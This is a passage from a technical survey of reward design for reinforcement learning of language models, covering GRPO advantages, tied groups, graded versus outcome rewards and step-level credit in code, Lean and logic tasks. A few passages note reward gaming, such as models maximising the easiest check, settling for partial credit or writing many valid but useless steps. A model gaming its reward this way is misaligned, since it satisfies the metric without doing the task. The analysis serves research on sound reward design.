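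## Whether graded scores give training more to learn from

A constant bonus like that 0.4 cancels out in group-based training because the advantage compares each rollout only with the others for the same problem. A decomposed reward can take more values than an outcome reward, but the extra values help only if they separate rollouts that an outcome reward would score the same.

### Only differences count

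Let $s_i = \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$ be the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make rollout *i* more likely. The gradient estimate for a group of *k* rollouts is the average of $A_i s_i$. Substituting the leave-one-out advantage and collecting the terms in pairs gives

$$g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i A_i s_i = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}(R_i - R_j)(s_i - s_j).$$

Each pair of rollouts adds to the gradient the difference in their rewards times the difference in their directions. A pair with equal rewards adds nothing, so if all the rewards in the group are equal, the gradient is zero. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is zero in that case, so implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and the result is still zero.

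*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from the general theory of policy gradients. It calls the effect an automatic curriculum, since a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the size of the update has a simple form. Suppose *c* of the *k* rollouts are correct, so the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma = \sqrt{c(k-c)}/k$. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of $(k-c)/(k\sigma)$ and each wrong one $-c/(k\sigma)$. Write $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ for the average directions of the correct and the wrong rollouts. The update is then

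$$g = \frac{c(k-c)}{k^2\sigma}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-).$$

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that GRPO's update scales with σ, the same standard deviation of the group's rewards that GRPO divides by. They call this the group-standard-deviation identity. With 16 rollouts, σ is 0.24 if one is correct, 0.5 if eight are, and zero if none or all are. Without the division, the update scales with σ² instead. The proof covers binary rewards and the first update on fresh rollouts, and it leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

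If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and its rollouts are independent, all *k* rollouts in a group get the same pass/fail score with probability $p^k + (1-p)^k$. At a 5% success rate, this happens in 44% of groups of 16. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no gradient. With groups of 64, the figure is 17%, partly because the model never solved 4.0% of the problems in 64 recorded attempts and solved 7.2% every time.

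Real training runs show similar waste. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged 16,882 training steps of ordinary GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight rollouts per group. The rewards tied in 58.77% of the steps, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

A decomposed reward can break ties only in groups where every program is wrong. If every program is correct, they all score 1 and the group stays tied. Groups where every program is wrong also become rarer as the model improves. In a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, the share of tied groups rose toward one because the model was mastering the problems, so grading the failures would not have changed the trend.

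### Three groups of four programs

The Countdown checker can give a wrong program 0.15, 0.30 or 0.50, depending on how far the program gets. A simpler reward, used for comparison, gives 1 to a correct answer and 0.1 to any wrong answer in the required format. The table shows leave-one-out advantages under both rewards.

| Group | Decomposed scores | Advantages | Simpler scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
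| All wrong, in different ways | 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.50 | −0.28, −0.08, +0.18, +0.18 | 0.1 for all four | 0 for all four |
| One correct, three legal but wrong | 1, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | +0.50, and −0.17 for the rest | 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | +0.90, and −0.30 for the rest |
| All legal but wrong | 0.50 for all four | 0 for all four | 0.1 for all four | 0 for all four |

With the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10, the all-wrong group with different failures could contain four programs: one that uses an undefined variable, one that computes 2 × 5, one that computes 5 × 3 − 2, and one that computes 2 × 3 + 5. The simpler reward gives all four the same score, so the problem contributes nothing to training. The decomposed reward separates five of the six pairs. Supporters of graded rewards have this case in mind, and they are right that grading helps here.

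When one program in a group of four is correct and the others are legal but wrong, grading adds no new distinctions and weakens the existing signal. Both rewards separate the correct program from the other three, but partial credit narrows the gap from 0.9 to 0.5. A higher learning rate could make up for this, but it would also enlarge the updates from groups that contain no correct program. Under GRPO the difference disappears. Each reward gives the group only two distinct values, so after normalisation both give 1.73 for the correct program and −0.58 for the others.

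If all four programs are legal but wrong, the decomposed reward gives training no more to learn from than the simpler one, because the checker gives them all the same score. When the target is 10, for example, a program that returns 11 scores the same as one that returns 13. This case may be the most important, because the programs fail only on the arithmetic.

That tie comes from this particular set of checks, and a developer could break it. The obvious method, scoring programs by their numerical distance from the target, is unreliable. With the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10, the programs for 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 and 2 + 3 × 5 = 17 each need one multiplication changed to an addition, but this method would rank them differently because one misses by 1 and the other by 7. With three or four numbers, a checker could instead list every valid solution and count the changes needed to reach the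 nearest one, though few other tasks allow this.

### When the extra signal runs out

When every answer in a group is wrong, the decomposed reward trains the model to run its program and use the numbers legally, but gives no information about which legal calculation reaches the target. It can still help indirectly, because a program must be legal to be correct.

Suppose that 30% of a model's programs for a hard problem are legal, and that 5% of the legal ones hit the target. The success rate is then 1.5%, and a group of 16 programs has a 21% chance of containing at least one correct program. If training on legality raises the legal share to 90% without changing the 5%, the success rate triples to 4.5%, and the chance rises to 52%. An outcome reward would then provide a useful signal in more than twice as many groups. But once nearly every program is legal, training on legality can raise the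 success rate little further, because still only 5% of legal programs hit the target.

The leave-one-out advantage shows exactly when a check stops contributing, because it splits into one term for each check:

$$A_i = \sum_m w_m\left(r_{m,i} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_{m,j}\right).$$

Here $r_{m,i}$ is 1 if rollout *i* passes check *m* and 0 otherwise, and $w_m$ is the check's weight. If every rollout passes or every rollout fails, the term is zero whatever the weight, so checks that are too easy or too hard contribute nothing.

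After training with the Countdown checker, a model with half a billion parameters wrote programs that ran 99.6% of the time, used the numbers legally 93% of the time, and hit the target 61.3% of the time. If those rates were the same for every problem, all 16 programs would run in about 94% of groups, so the checks for format, parsing and execution, which have a combined weight of 0.30, would have almost no effect on the gradient. At least one program would break the number rule in about 69% of groups, so that check could still matter. In practice, failures cluster on the harder problems, so fewer groups would have a mix of passes and failures on either kind of check.

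The average reward doesn't show whether a model is still learning from each check. It rises by 0.30 when the model learns to write programs that run, and it stays higher even after the model can no longer learn from those checks. A more useful measure is the share of groups in which each check has both passes and failures. Recording it requires no extra checks, since the checker has already produced the results.

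Supervised fine-tuning makes saturation happen earlier, because a model that has learned the program language from examples may pass the parsing check from the start of reinforcement learning. The decomposed reward can therefore add the most early in training, on hard problems where groups seldom contain a correct program, and where the programs fail at different checks. A developer can measure all three conditions before training by sampling a few hundred groups from the starting model and counting how many groups have the same score for every program under each reward.

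### What normalisation does to partial credit

GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which made the size of the SQL bonus irrelevant, can also erase the difference between partial and full credit. Suppose all four programs in a group are wrong, but three misuse the numbers and score 0.30, while the fourth is legal and scores 0.50. GRPO gives the legal program an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. These are the same advantages as in the group with one correct program, so GRPO encourages a wrong answer as strongly as it would encourage the only right one. The leave-one-out advantages are 0.20 for the legal but wrong program and 0.50 for the correct one, in proportion to the weights of the two checks.

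This happens most on hard problems, where correct programs are rare and the best program in a group is often a near miss. Weights chosen to keep partial credit small have no effect in such a group, which can strengthen any incentive to settle for partial credit.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for rewards with several parts. It proposes normalising each check's score separately within the group, taking the weighted sum, and then rescaling across the whole batch. Before the final rescaling, the correct program in the Countdown examples would get 0.87 and the near miss 0.35, which restores the ratio of 0.50 to 0.20.

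In tool calling, where a model has to call the right functions in the right format, the method scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On mathematics with a limit on answer length, it raised accuracy on AIME problems by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another. GRPO's correctness score in the mathematics experiments began to fall after about 400 steps, while the method's score kept rising.

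Dropping the division by the standard deviation, which seems simpler, did not help much in their tests. On tool calling, it matched the improvement in correctness, but the format score failed to converge. This is some evidence against relying on the leave-one-out advantage, which also omits the division. It is indirect, though, because their format and correctness scores were separate rewards on different scales, while the Countdown checks are nested and their weights add up to 1.

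*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adopts the same method partly because opposing rewards can cancel out. The total then hardly varies, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation turns noise into large advantages. The Countdown checks can't conflict in this way because they are nested, but a reward that combined correctness with brevity could.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model often maximises the easiest reward, whatever its weight. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one is satisfied. In Countdown, that would mean giving credit for parsing only to programs that hit the target. This would remove the incentive to write programs that only parse, but it would also remove every score between failure and success, so groups of all-wrong programs would tie again.

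### Other ways to deal with tied groups

Besides changing the reward, researchers can replace tied groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples more groups than it needs and discards those in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Bay and Yearick compared it with GRPO in their simulation, which reduced each of 6,000 problems to a single adjustable success rate. DAPO learned fastest, but it had to draw 3.5 times as many samples. It also can't help with a problem that the model never solves, because resampling will never produce a mixed group.

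Resampling and grading can work against each other. Filtering only on correctness would discard the all-wrong group with scores of 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.50, the kind of group for which the decomposed reward is most useful. A developer who uses both should keep the groups whose total rewards differ. This would discard fewer groups and require less resampling, but the model would learn only legality from some of the groups kept.

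The rollouts in a larger group are less likely to all get the same score. If a model solves a problem half the time, Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 rollouts are enough for the average GRPO update to reach 95% of its size in a very large group. A 5% success rate requires 69. Extra rollouts may also bring diminishing returns. Mishra and colleagues examined the gradients of a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and found that the rollouts' contributions lay mostly along about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight rollouts. The model still learned faster with larger groups.

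Yu and colleagues survey methods that keep tied groups, in which every answer receives the same reward, and find a signal elsewhere. RL-ZVP constructs advantages for these groups from the model's uncertainty about each token, and RE-GRPO has a language model repair failed attempts and trains on the results. A related method, GRESO, instead predicts which problems will tie and skips them before sampling. Yao (2026) studies tied groups in Countdown, where answers can fail in different ways and still receive the same reward. Yao proposes showing the model what happened when the checker ran its answer, hoping that it will later make the same corrections without that feedback.

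A program checker already identifies which line failed, so it can provide that feedback without extra work. The feedback can be a number for the training algorithm or text for the model. The number is simpler to use, but it doesn't show the model which line to change.

### Does outcome feedback contain less information?

Failing to learn from tied groups is a limitation of the training algorithm. Sixteen wrong answers show that none of those sixteen programs works, but a method that only compares them with each other can't use that information. Whether outcome feedback is inherently less informative than feedback on each step is a separate question, which theorists answer by comparing how many examples any algorithm would need with each kind of feedback.

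Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, find no large inherent gap. Their learner has a fixed collection of attempts, each with only a total reward. It looks for a reward function for single steps whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, then trains as if it had observed those step rewards all along. For attempts of *H* steps, they bound the error in the estimated value of a policy π by a quantity proportional to

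$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where *N* is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. *C* is the coverage coefficient. It measures how much more often π takes any particular step than the policy that produced the data. For a given *C*, the number of attempts needed grows as a power of *H* and not exponentially.

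The result depends on four assumptions: the data already exist, the total reward is a sum of step rewards, the true reward function is among the candidates, and *C* is not too large. Group-based training violates the first, because the model produces new rollouts as it learns. The second and third are plausible for some tasks but harder to justify for Countdown, because whether an operation is right depends on the other operations.

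Coverage is the most doubtful assumption for language models. If a "step" includes all the text before it, only one path leads to each final step. *C* is then as large as the ratio of the probabilities the two policies give to an entire output, and that ratio can grow exponentially with the output's length. In Countdown, a state could instead include only the numbers still available, so that different programs pass through the same states. A problem with three or four numbers then has few states, so adequate coverage is realistic.

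A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), drops the assumption that the data already exist. It shows that a learner can explore efficiently with outcome rewards alone if some distribution of steps covers what all the candidate policies do and the learner's function classes are rich enough. When each action has a fixed result, as in writing text, a simpler algorithm works with weaker assumptions. But the paper also constructs a two-step problem that is easy to learn with step rewards and requires exponentially many samples with outcome rewards. The number of samples grows with the complexity of the reward function, so outcome feedback may not be enough even for a short chain.

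Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives a gap that grows with the length of the chain. In this model, each later step shrinks the detectable difference between a good and a bad early step by at least a fixed factor. The number of samples needed to judge a step from the outcome therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps that follow it. In a factory-line example where each stage preserves 85% of the signal, 10,000 tested items are enough to judge a stage about 47 steps before the end. Emadi notes that this does not contradict Jia and colleagues, because the coverage coefficient in such a process also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

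In Emadi's analysis, additional rollouts from the same starting point help only to a limited extent. If the outcomes of any two rollouts have a correlation of ρ, any number of rollouts is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, even sixty-four rollouts are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

Emadi assumes a fixed policy and a steady loss of signal. But training changes the policy, and a program may preserve more of the signal than free-form text because a wrong value in one line passes exactly into the next. The more important difference is length, since a Countdown program with four numbers has only three operations and Emadi's bound is a serious obstacle for much longer chains. The bound is more relevant to free-form reasoning that runs to hundreds of steps.

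Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, finds a smaller gap. For a chain of *n* steps, training without step labels requires about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples as training with them, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. In an experiment on MATH problems averaging 14.3 steps, the ratio was 4.8, compared with a predicted 5.4. The theorem assumes that models can reach the same answers through different intermediate steps, as most language models can. Guo notes that this gap is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues, which allows gaps that grow as a power of the chain's length.

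But Guo's theorem is about learning a verifier, a function that judges whether a given chain is correct. Guo argues that the saving carries over to reinforcement learning with step rewards, though the theorem does not cover training a policy. For a constrained program, the checker is already an exact verifier, so nobody needs to collect the examples that Guo counts for learning one.

Jia, Emadi and Guo all compare feedback on the whole attempt with feedback on its steps, so none of these results is directly about decomposed rewards. A decomposed reward still gives the whole program one number, which in their terms makes it outcome feedback with more possible values. A proof that step feedback needs fewer samples therefore supports methods that score steps, but it doesn't support adding checks for parsing and execution.

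### An experiment with small models

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared graded and outcome rewards directly. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K for 580 steps, with five rollouts per problem and the same settings throughout. The outcome reward was 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. The graded reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for chains more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also tested three weighted mixtures of the two.

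| Weight on matching steps | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |

Palandye and colleagues call the step-matching score a process reward, but it is a single number for the whole rollout. The experiment therefore tests a graded reward, which makes it more relevant to program checkers than the term "process reward" suggests. The ten-point gap between the two pure rewards is large compared with the sampling error, which is about 1.4 points in each score with 1,319 test questions. However, they trained each model only once, and variation between training runs could add much more error.

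The step-matching reward has more possible scores than the outcome reward, but it also uses the intermediate values in the reference solutions, and some of the gain may come from this extra information. A Countdown problem has only the numbers and the target, with no reference solution, and its checks for parsing and legality give no information about the right intermediate values.

The mixture with a weight of 0.1 on matching steps is a useful test of how grading helps. When all five answers are wrong or all five are right, the outcome part is the same for every rollout, so it doesn't affect the advantages, and GRPO's division cancels the 0.1. The advantages are then the same as with a weight of 0.9 or 1. The weight matters only in groups with both right and wrong answers.

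This mixture did 4.45 points worse than the outcome reward alone, though it should have had most of the benefit if that benefit came mainly from letting the model learn from tied groups. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted. The step-matching reward may also help mainly by ranking rollouts differently in mixed groups, where a weight of 0.1 leaves it little influence. Or the low score may be the result of one unlucky run. Repeating the runs with several random seeds and recording how many groups tied on the final answer would help separate these explanations.

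Higher accuracy did not come with better reasoning. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the chains from the model trained only on matching steps were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome training and 60% for the mixture with a weight of 0.9. The step-matching model's chains also differed more from the reference length, by an average of 6.49 steps compared with 3.64 for outcome training. The abstract describes the opposite result on both measures. Even the share of steps that matched the reference, which the reward was meant to increase, was 0.64, compared with 0.77 after outcome training.

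## Giving credit to individual steps

A decomposed reward and Palandye and colleagues' step-matching reward each give one score to a whole rollout. Written token by token, the gradient estimate is

$$g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \sum_t A_{i,t}\, \nabla \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $A_{i,t}$ is the advantage of token *t* in rollout *i*. With one score per rollout, $A_{i,t}$ equals $A_i$ for every token, however many checks went into the score.

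With the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10, one wrong program computes `a = 5 * 3` and then `answer = a - 2`, which gives 13. Another computes `a = 2 + 3` and then `answer = a * 5`, which gives 25. Both are legal but miss the target, so the Countdown checker gives each 0.50. The first program can't reach 10 after its opening line, because no operation on 15 and 2 gives 10. The second would be correct if its last line added 5 instead of multiplying by 5. Because all the lines in a program share one score, training pushes the good line `a = 2 + 3` in the same direction as the bad line after it. Over many rollouts the good line will appear more often in correct programs, so the model can still learn to prefer it, but this is slow when correct programs are rare.

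### Boundaries, checks and routing

To score steps separately, a developer needs step boundaries, a check for each step, and a rule that assigns each check's result to the tokens that produced it. Some systems with "step-level" rewards have the boundaries and checks but average the results into one number.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) has all three. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Lean's parser supplies the boundaries between tactics, and its error log shows which tactics failed. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. Otherwise, the tactics before the first error get one fixed score, and the failed tactic and everything after it get another. The later tactics share the failed tactic's score because they build on an invalid step. Kim and Yun subtract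 the group's mean outcome reward from each tactic's score and add the result to the outcome advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. If every proof in a group fails, the outcome advantage is zero, but the tactic scores still provide a signal.

With 64 attempts per theorem, STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model, proved 56.7% of the MiniF2F benchmark before this training and 59.2% after it. On ProofNet, the share stayed at about 19%. These comparisons include any improvement that reinforcement learning would have produced without tactic scores. Kim and Yun also report that this training did better than outcome-only training in most settings.

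In an arithmetic program, line breaks separate the steps, and routing credit to each step is easy. The steps are hard to check because any line that runs is arithmetically correct, so checking the arithmetic can't reveal a bad step as it can in a typed trace.

### Asking the model what a program does

A developer can create something to check by making the model predict each value. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, give a model a finished Python program and an input and ask what happens when the program runs. The interpreter records each statement it executes and the variables after it. Fixed code turns this record into two kinds of question: which line runs next, and what value and type a variable has after a given line. Each program yields 7.8 questions on average, and each question has one right answer. The reward is

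$$R = 2\left[(1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{output}} + \alpha\, \frac{\text{questions answered correctly}}{\text{questions asked}}\right],$$

where $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the model predicts the program's final output correctly and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5.

*ExecVerify* checks single steps, but its formula averages the results into one score for the whole rollout. It therefore tests a graded reward with unusually detailed checks, and the training algorithm doesn't receive information about which prediction was wrong.

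Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on short programs that they had another language model write. They discarded programs whose output the starting model predicted correctly in more than three of ten tries. The fine-tuning runs used 30,000 examples for SFT and another 30,000 for GRPO.

| Training | Final output (CRUXEval) | Variable values and types | Next line | Average of seven measures |
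|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 60.8 |
| RL on final answers | 74.9 | 65.1 | 50.4 | 71.4 |
| SFT, then RL on final answers | 83.5 | 67.2 | 51.4 | 76.3 |
| SFT, then RL with step questions | 85.6 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 80.8 |

The step questions added 4.5 points to the average, enough to pass the 32-billion-parameter model of the same family, which scored 77.9. But over 90% of that gain came from the two measures that use the same kinds of question as the training. The other five rose by about half a point on average, and one of them, predicting a program's input from its output, fell from 84.3 to 81.0.

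The code generation result is better evidence of a general benefit. After another round of reinforcement learning on unit tests, the model trained with step questions averaged 57.1 on code generation, compared with 54.9 for the model trained on final answers.

The model learned mainly what the reward scored. When Tang and colleagues still asked both kinds of question but scored only those about variables, the next-line measure dropped from 73.0 to 54.6. Scoring only the next-line questions lowered the variable measure from 74.5 to 68.8.

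Developers can also use execution traces for imitation. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) fine-tunes a model on traces that a larger model has translated into prose, and compares this with fine-tuning on raw traces. Tang and colleagues object that the supervised fine-tuning loss compares wording and never checks whether a predicted value is right.

Their evidence that reinforcement learning works better than imitation is weaker than the scores suggest, because the models they compared learned from different programs. SemCoder and CODEI/O, two models fine-tuned from the same base on teacher-written explanations, averaged 63.2 and 60.1, far below the 80.8 reached with reinforcement learning. But the base model could already solve about 70% of a sample of SemCoder's problems, and about half of a CODEI/O sample was too hard even for strong models.

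Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model separately on 15,000 examples from each of several sources, including traces translated into prose, and their own data gave the best results. All these models learned by imitation, so the test compares datasets, not training methods. Tang and colleagues did not include a model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same trace questions. As a first stage, imitation raised the average from 71.4 to 76.3, slightly more than the step questions added, even though the run without imitation had twice as many examples for reinforcement learning.

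*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual steps, which *ExecVerify* does not. It inserts print statements into the program, has the model predict what each will print, and gives each prediction its own advantage relative to other rollouts' predictions at the same point. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.1% on CRUXEval, compared with 86.0% for CodeReasoner-7B, which learned from final answers. The two systems also differ in data and prompts, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of step-level credit.

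### Finding where a program goes wrong

When a model writes the program itself, there may be no stated values to check. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, compare the program's run with that of a reference solution. They sort each rollout into one of four groups:

- If the program has a syntax or runtime error, the tokens at the reported location get the whole advantage.
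- If the program breaks constraints drawn from the reference, or its structure is too different, all tokens share the advantage equally.
- If the program is correct, all tokens share the advantage equally.
- If the program runs and resembles the reference but fails a test, the block where the two runs first differ gets the whole advantage.

To find that block, the system runs both programs on the first failing test and records their variables at the end of each block. If $S_k$ is the program's state after block *k*, the block to blame is

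$$k^* = \min\{k : S_k \neq S_k^{\text{ref}}\}.$$

Each token in the faulty block gets the rollout's advantage divided by the number of tokens in the block, and all other tokens get zero. In a program of 200 tokens with a faulty block of 10, each token in the block gets 20 times what it would get if the advantage were divided equally among all 200.

In one example, the program should return the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. The model wrote `>=` where the comparison needed `>`, so for the list 1, 3, 3, 5 the program returned 4 instead of 3. Its run first differs from a correct program's run when it compares the two 3s. Ordinary GRPO would penalise the whole program, but this method penalises only the block with the comparison.

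Kumar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-6.7B on APPS+, a set of programming problems with tests and reference solutions, using 16 rollouts per problem. They then changed which parts of each rollout received the advantage.

| Tokens that get the advantage | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally (GRPO) | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| A random block that ran | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| The last block where the runs differ | 80.2 | 67.5 |
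| The first block where the runs differ | 82.1 | 68.9 |

This is the order we would expect if finding the cause mattered, but the differences are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 3.1 points is five problems. The full method also adds constraints to the prompt and the reward, which plain GRPO lacks. The comparison with a random block is therefore cleaner, and it shows a gain of 2.5 points on HumanEval and 1.8 on MBPP. The strongest rival, *CodeRL+* (2025), which also trains the model on execution behaviour, scored 81.6 and 67.4 in the same tests.

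The system also relies on a language model to read the traces and pick the faulty block, so it is not a checker in the strict sense. It uses a model because matching two differently written programs block by block is hard for fixed code. The results in the table come from using a 7-billion-parameter model in that role. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method scored 78.9 and 66.1, no better than ordinary GRPO.

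The trained model's score of 78.9 is 8.2 points above what the smaller helper model scores when it writes code itself, and Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the trained model isn't just copying its helper. But the trained model already scored 78.6 before this training, so it had little to copy. The paper's other controls are more convincing. Fine-tuning on code written by the helper lowered the score to 60.9, and using the helper's judgments as a reward gave 76.3.

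The formula can reward mistakes when programs get partial credit for passing some of the tests. Suppose four programs pass 80%, 20%, 20% and 0% of the tests. The best one has an advantage of +0.5 because the group's mean is 30%. If its failure is a logic error, the formula assigns the whole +0.5 to the block with the error, and training makes that error more likely. Setting positive advantages to zero on blamed blocks would prevent this.

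A reference run is also a poor guide when a problem has several solutions. If the reference for the Countdown example starts with 2 + 3, a program that starts with 3 + 5 differs from it at the first step, even though adding the 2 next would still give 10. Kumar and colleagues exclude programs whose structure differs too much from the reference, but that would not exclude this program, because its structure is the same.

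### Separate proofs, separate advantages

A proof assistant can check each proof directly, without a reference run. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to logic problems in which the model must decide from some premises whether a statement *P* is true, false or unknown. Before answering, the model writes three separate arguments: one for *P* with a Lean proof, one against *P* with a Lean proof of its negation, and one that the premises establish neither *P* nor its negation.

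Each path *r* in rollout *i* gets a local reward for up to three things: a correct verdict, a proof that Lean accepts, and a verdict that agrees with the proof and the final answer. The third path has no proof, so it gets no proof reward. If the positive path correctly concludes that *P* is true but its proof fails, it gets credit for the verdict but not for the proof or consistency.

The system normalises these rewards across the group separately for each kind of path, which gives a local advantage $A^{L}_{i,r}$. The advantage of each token is then

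$$A_{i,t} = A^{G}_i + \lambda \sum_{r} M_{i,t,r}\, A^{L}_{i,r},$$

where $A^{G}_i$ is the ordinary advantage from the final answer and the format, λ sets the weight of the local part, and $M_{i,t,r}$ is 1 if token *t* belongs to path *r* and 0 otherwise. The final answer's tokens get only $A^{G}_i$.

Chen and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 5,976 problems from six datasets and tested them on 1,700 more. They kept only problems that they could state in Lean and, where the answer was true or false, prove there, so the scores apply to problems already known to suit the method. At test time, the full system also sends Lean's error messages back to the model, which can repair a failed proof up to three times. The results for Qwen3-8B separate training from repair:

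| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problem in ordinary language, no training | 80.70% |
| Problem stated in Lean, no training | 90.00% |
| Lean, GRPO with random rewards | 91.94% |
| Lean, GRPO on answer and format | 92.70% |
| Lean, GRPO with path advantages | 93.67% |
| Lean, no training, proof repair | 92.64% |
| Lean, path advantages and proof repair | 96.53% |

Path advantages added 0.97 points to ordinary GRPO, or about 16 questions out of 1,700. Proof repair then added 2.86. The full system beat the best rival, LogicReward, by 1.83 points, but without repair it would have been about a point behind. No run combined ordinary GRPO with proof repair, so it is unclear whether path advantages still help once a system can repair its proofs. The gain from ordinary GRPO is also hard to interpret, since training with random rewards produced most of the same gain.

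A second experiment gives stronger evidence that routing matters. Chen and colleagues kept the checks and the training budget fixed and changed only which tokens received each local advantage. Assigning each advantage to its own path scored 93.67%. Spreading it over the whole response, which is close to what a decomposed reward does, scored 90.76%, worse than leaving the path rewards out. Assigning the advantages to random stretches of text scored 86.86%, and swapping the positive and negative paths scored 72.75%. Correct routing scored about one point above ordinary GRPO, while the swap scored 20 points below it. A bug in the code that matches tokens to steps could therefore lower the score much more than correct routing raises it, so that code needs its own tests.

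A proof that Lean accepts shows that *P* follows from the formal premises, but not that those premises match the original text. If both proof attempts fail, that doesn't show that the answer is unknown, because a better prover might have found a proof.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A step can pass its check and still be useless. In Countdown, `t = 2 * 5` is correct arithmetic whether or not the program uses `t`. Kim and Yun note that Lean can accept a tactic that doesn't help finish the proof. A model that gets credit for each valid step could write many easy ones.

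*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) addresses one form of the problem. Its method builds a graph of which steps later steps rely on and passes credit backward from the final answer, so a correct step that no later step uses gets little credit. For a constrained program, this graph can be read directly from the code, because the variable names show which lines feed into `answer`. But the graph alone would give credit to a mistake like `a = 5 * 3`, which feeds into the answer and makes the target unreachable. The method therefore also estimates whether each step moves the reasoning toward the correct answer.

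Adding up valid steps can also favour a model that solves fewer problems. Emadi distinguishes the expected number of valid steps from the probability that all of them are valid. Suppose a problem takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, averages nine valid steps but completes only 35% of its chains without an error. A second model gets all ten steps right half the time and six right otherwise, so it averages eight valid steps but completes 50% of its chains without an error. If the reward is the number of valid steps, the first model earns more on average.

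Some attempts to reward progress directly have failed. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried scoring each Lean tactic by how it changed the number of goals left to prove, which worked slightly worse than a plain reward for success or failure. The number of goals is an unreliable measure of progress because a good tactic often splits one hard goal into several easy ones. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many process rewards, including rule-based matching of intermediate values and judgments by a language model. None helped in tests on three model sizes and two datasets, and any plausible signal was specific to one kind of task.

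A better definition of progress is the change in the chance of success. Kim and Yun interpret their method as an approximation to this. They treat the value of a partial proof as the probability that it can still become a complete one. In Countdown, a checker can calculate something similar exactly by searching for a way to reach the target from the numbers that remain. With the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10, the target stays within reach only if the first step is an addition. The checker could penalise only the line that puts the target out of reach, which is the first line of the program that ends in 13 and the second line of the one that ends in 25. The search is quick with three or four numbers, but it is impractical for most tasks because the checker has to be able to solve the problem itself.

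### Rewarding new deductions

Logic puzzles also allow a strong check, because a solver can determine what follows from the clues. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model alternate between a sentence of ordinary reasoning and a formal statement that the solver Z3 can read. A statement is valid if it follows from the clues and the puzzle's general rules. A valid statement is novel if it does not repeat a clue and does not follow from the general rules and the model's earlier statements alone.

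In one of their puzzles, Bob lives in the house where someone drinks tea, and the person in house 2 drinks tea. "Bob lives in house 2" is a novel deduction. "Bob does not live in house 1" would then be valid but not novel, because it follows from the previous step and the rule that each person has one house.

The reward, which they call SPRING, combines the solver's findings with the final answer:

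$$R = r_{\text{base}} + (0.5 + 0.5\, r_{\text{accuracy}})\, r_{\text{proc}},$$

$$r_{\text{proc}} = 0.40\, r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\, r_{\text{consistency}} - 0.15\, r_{\text{contra}}.$$

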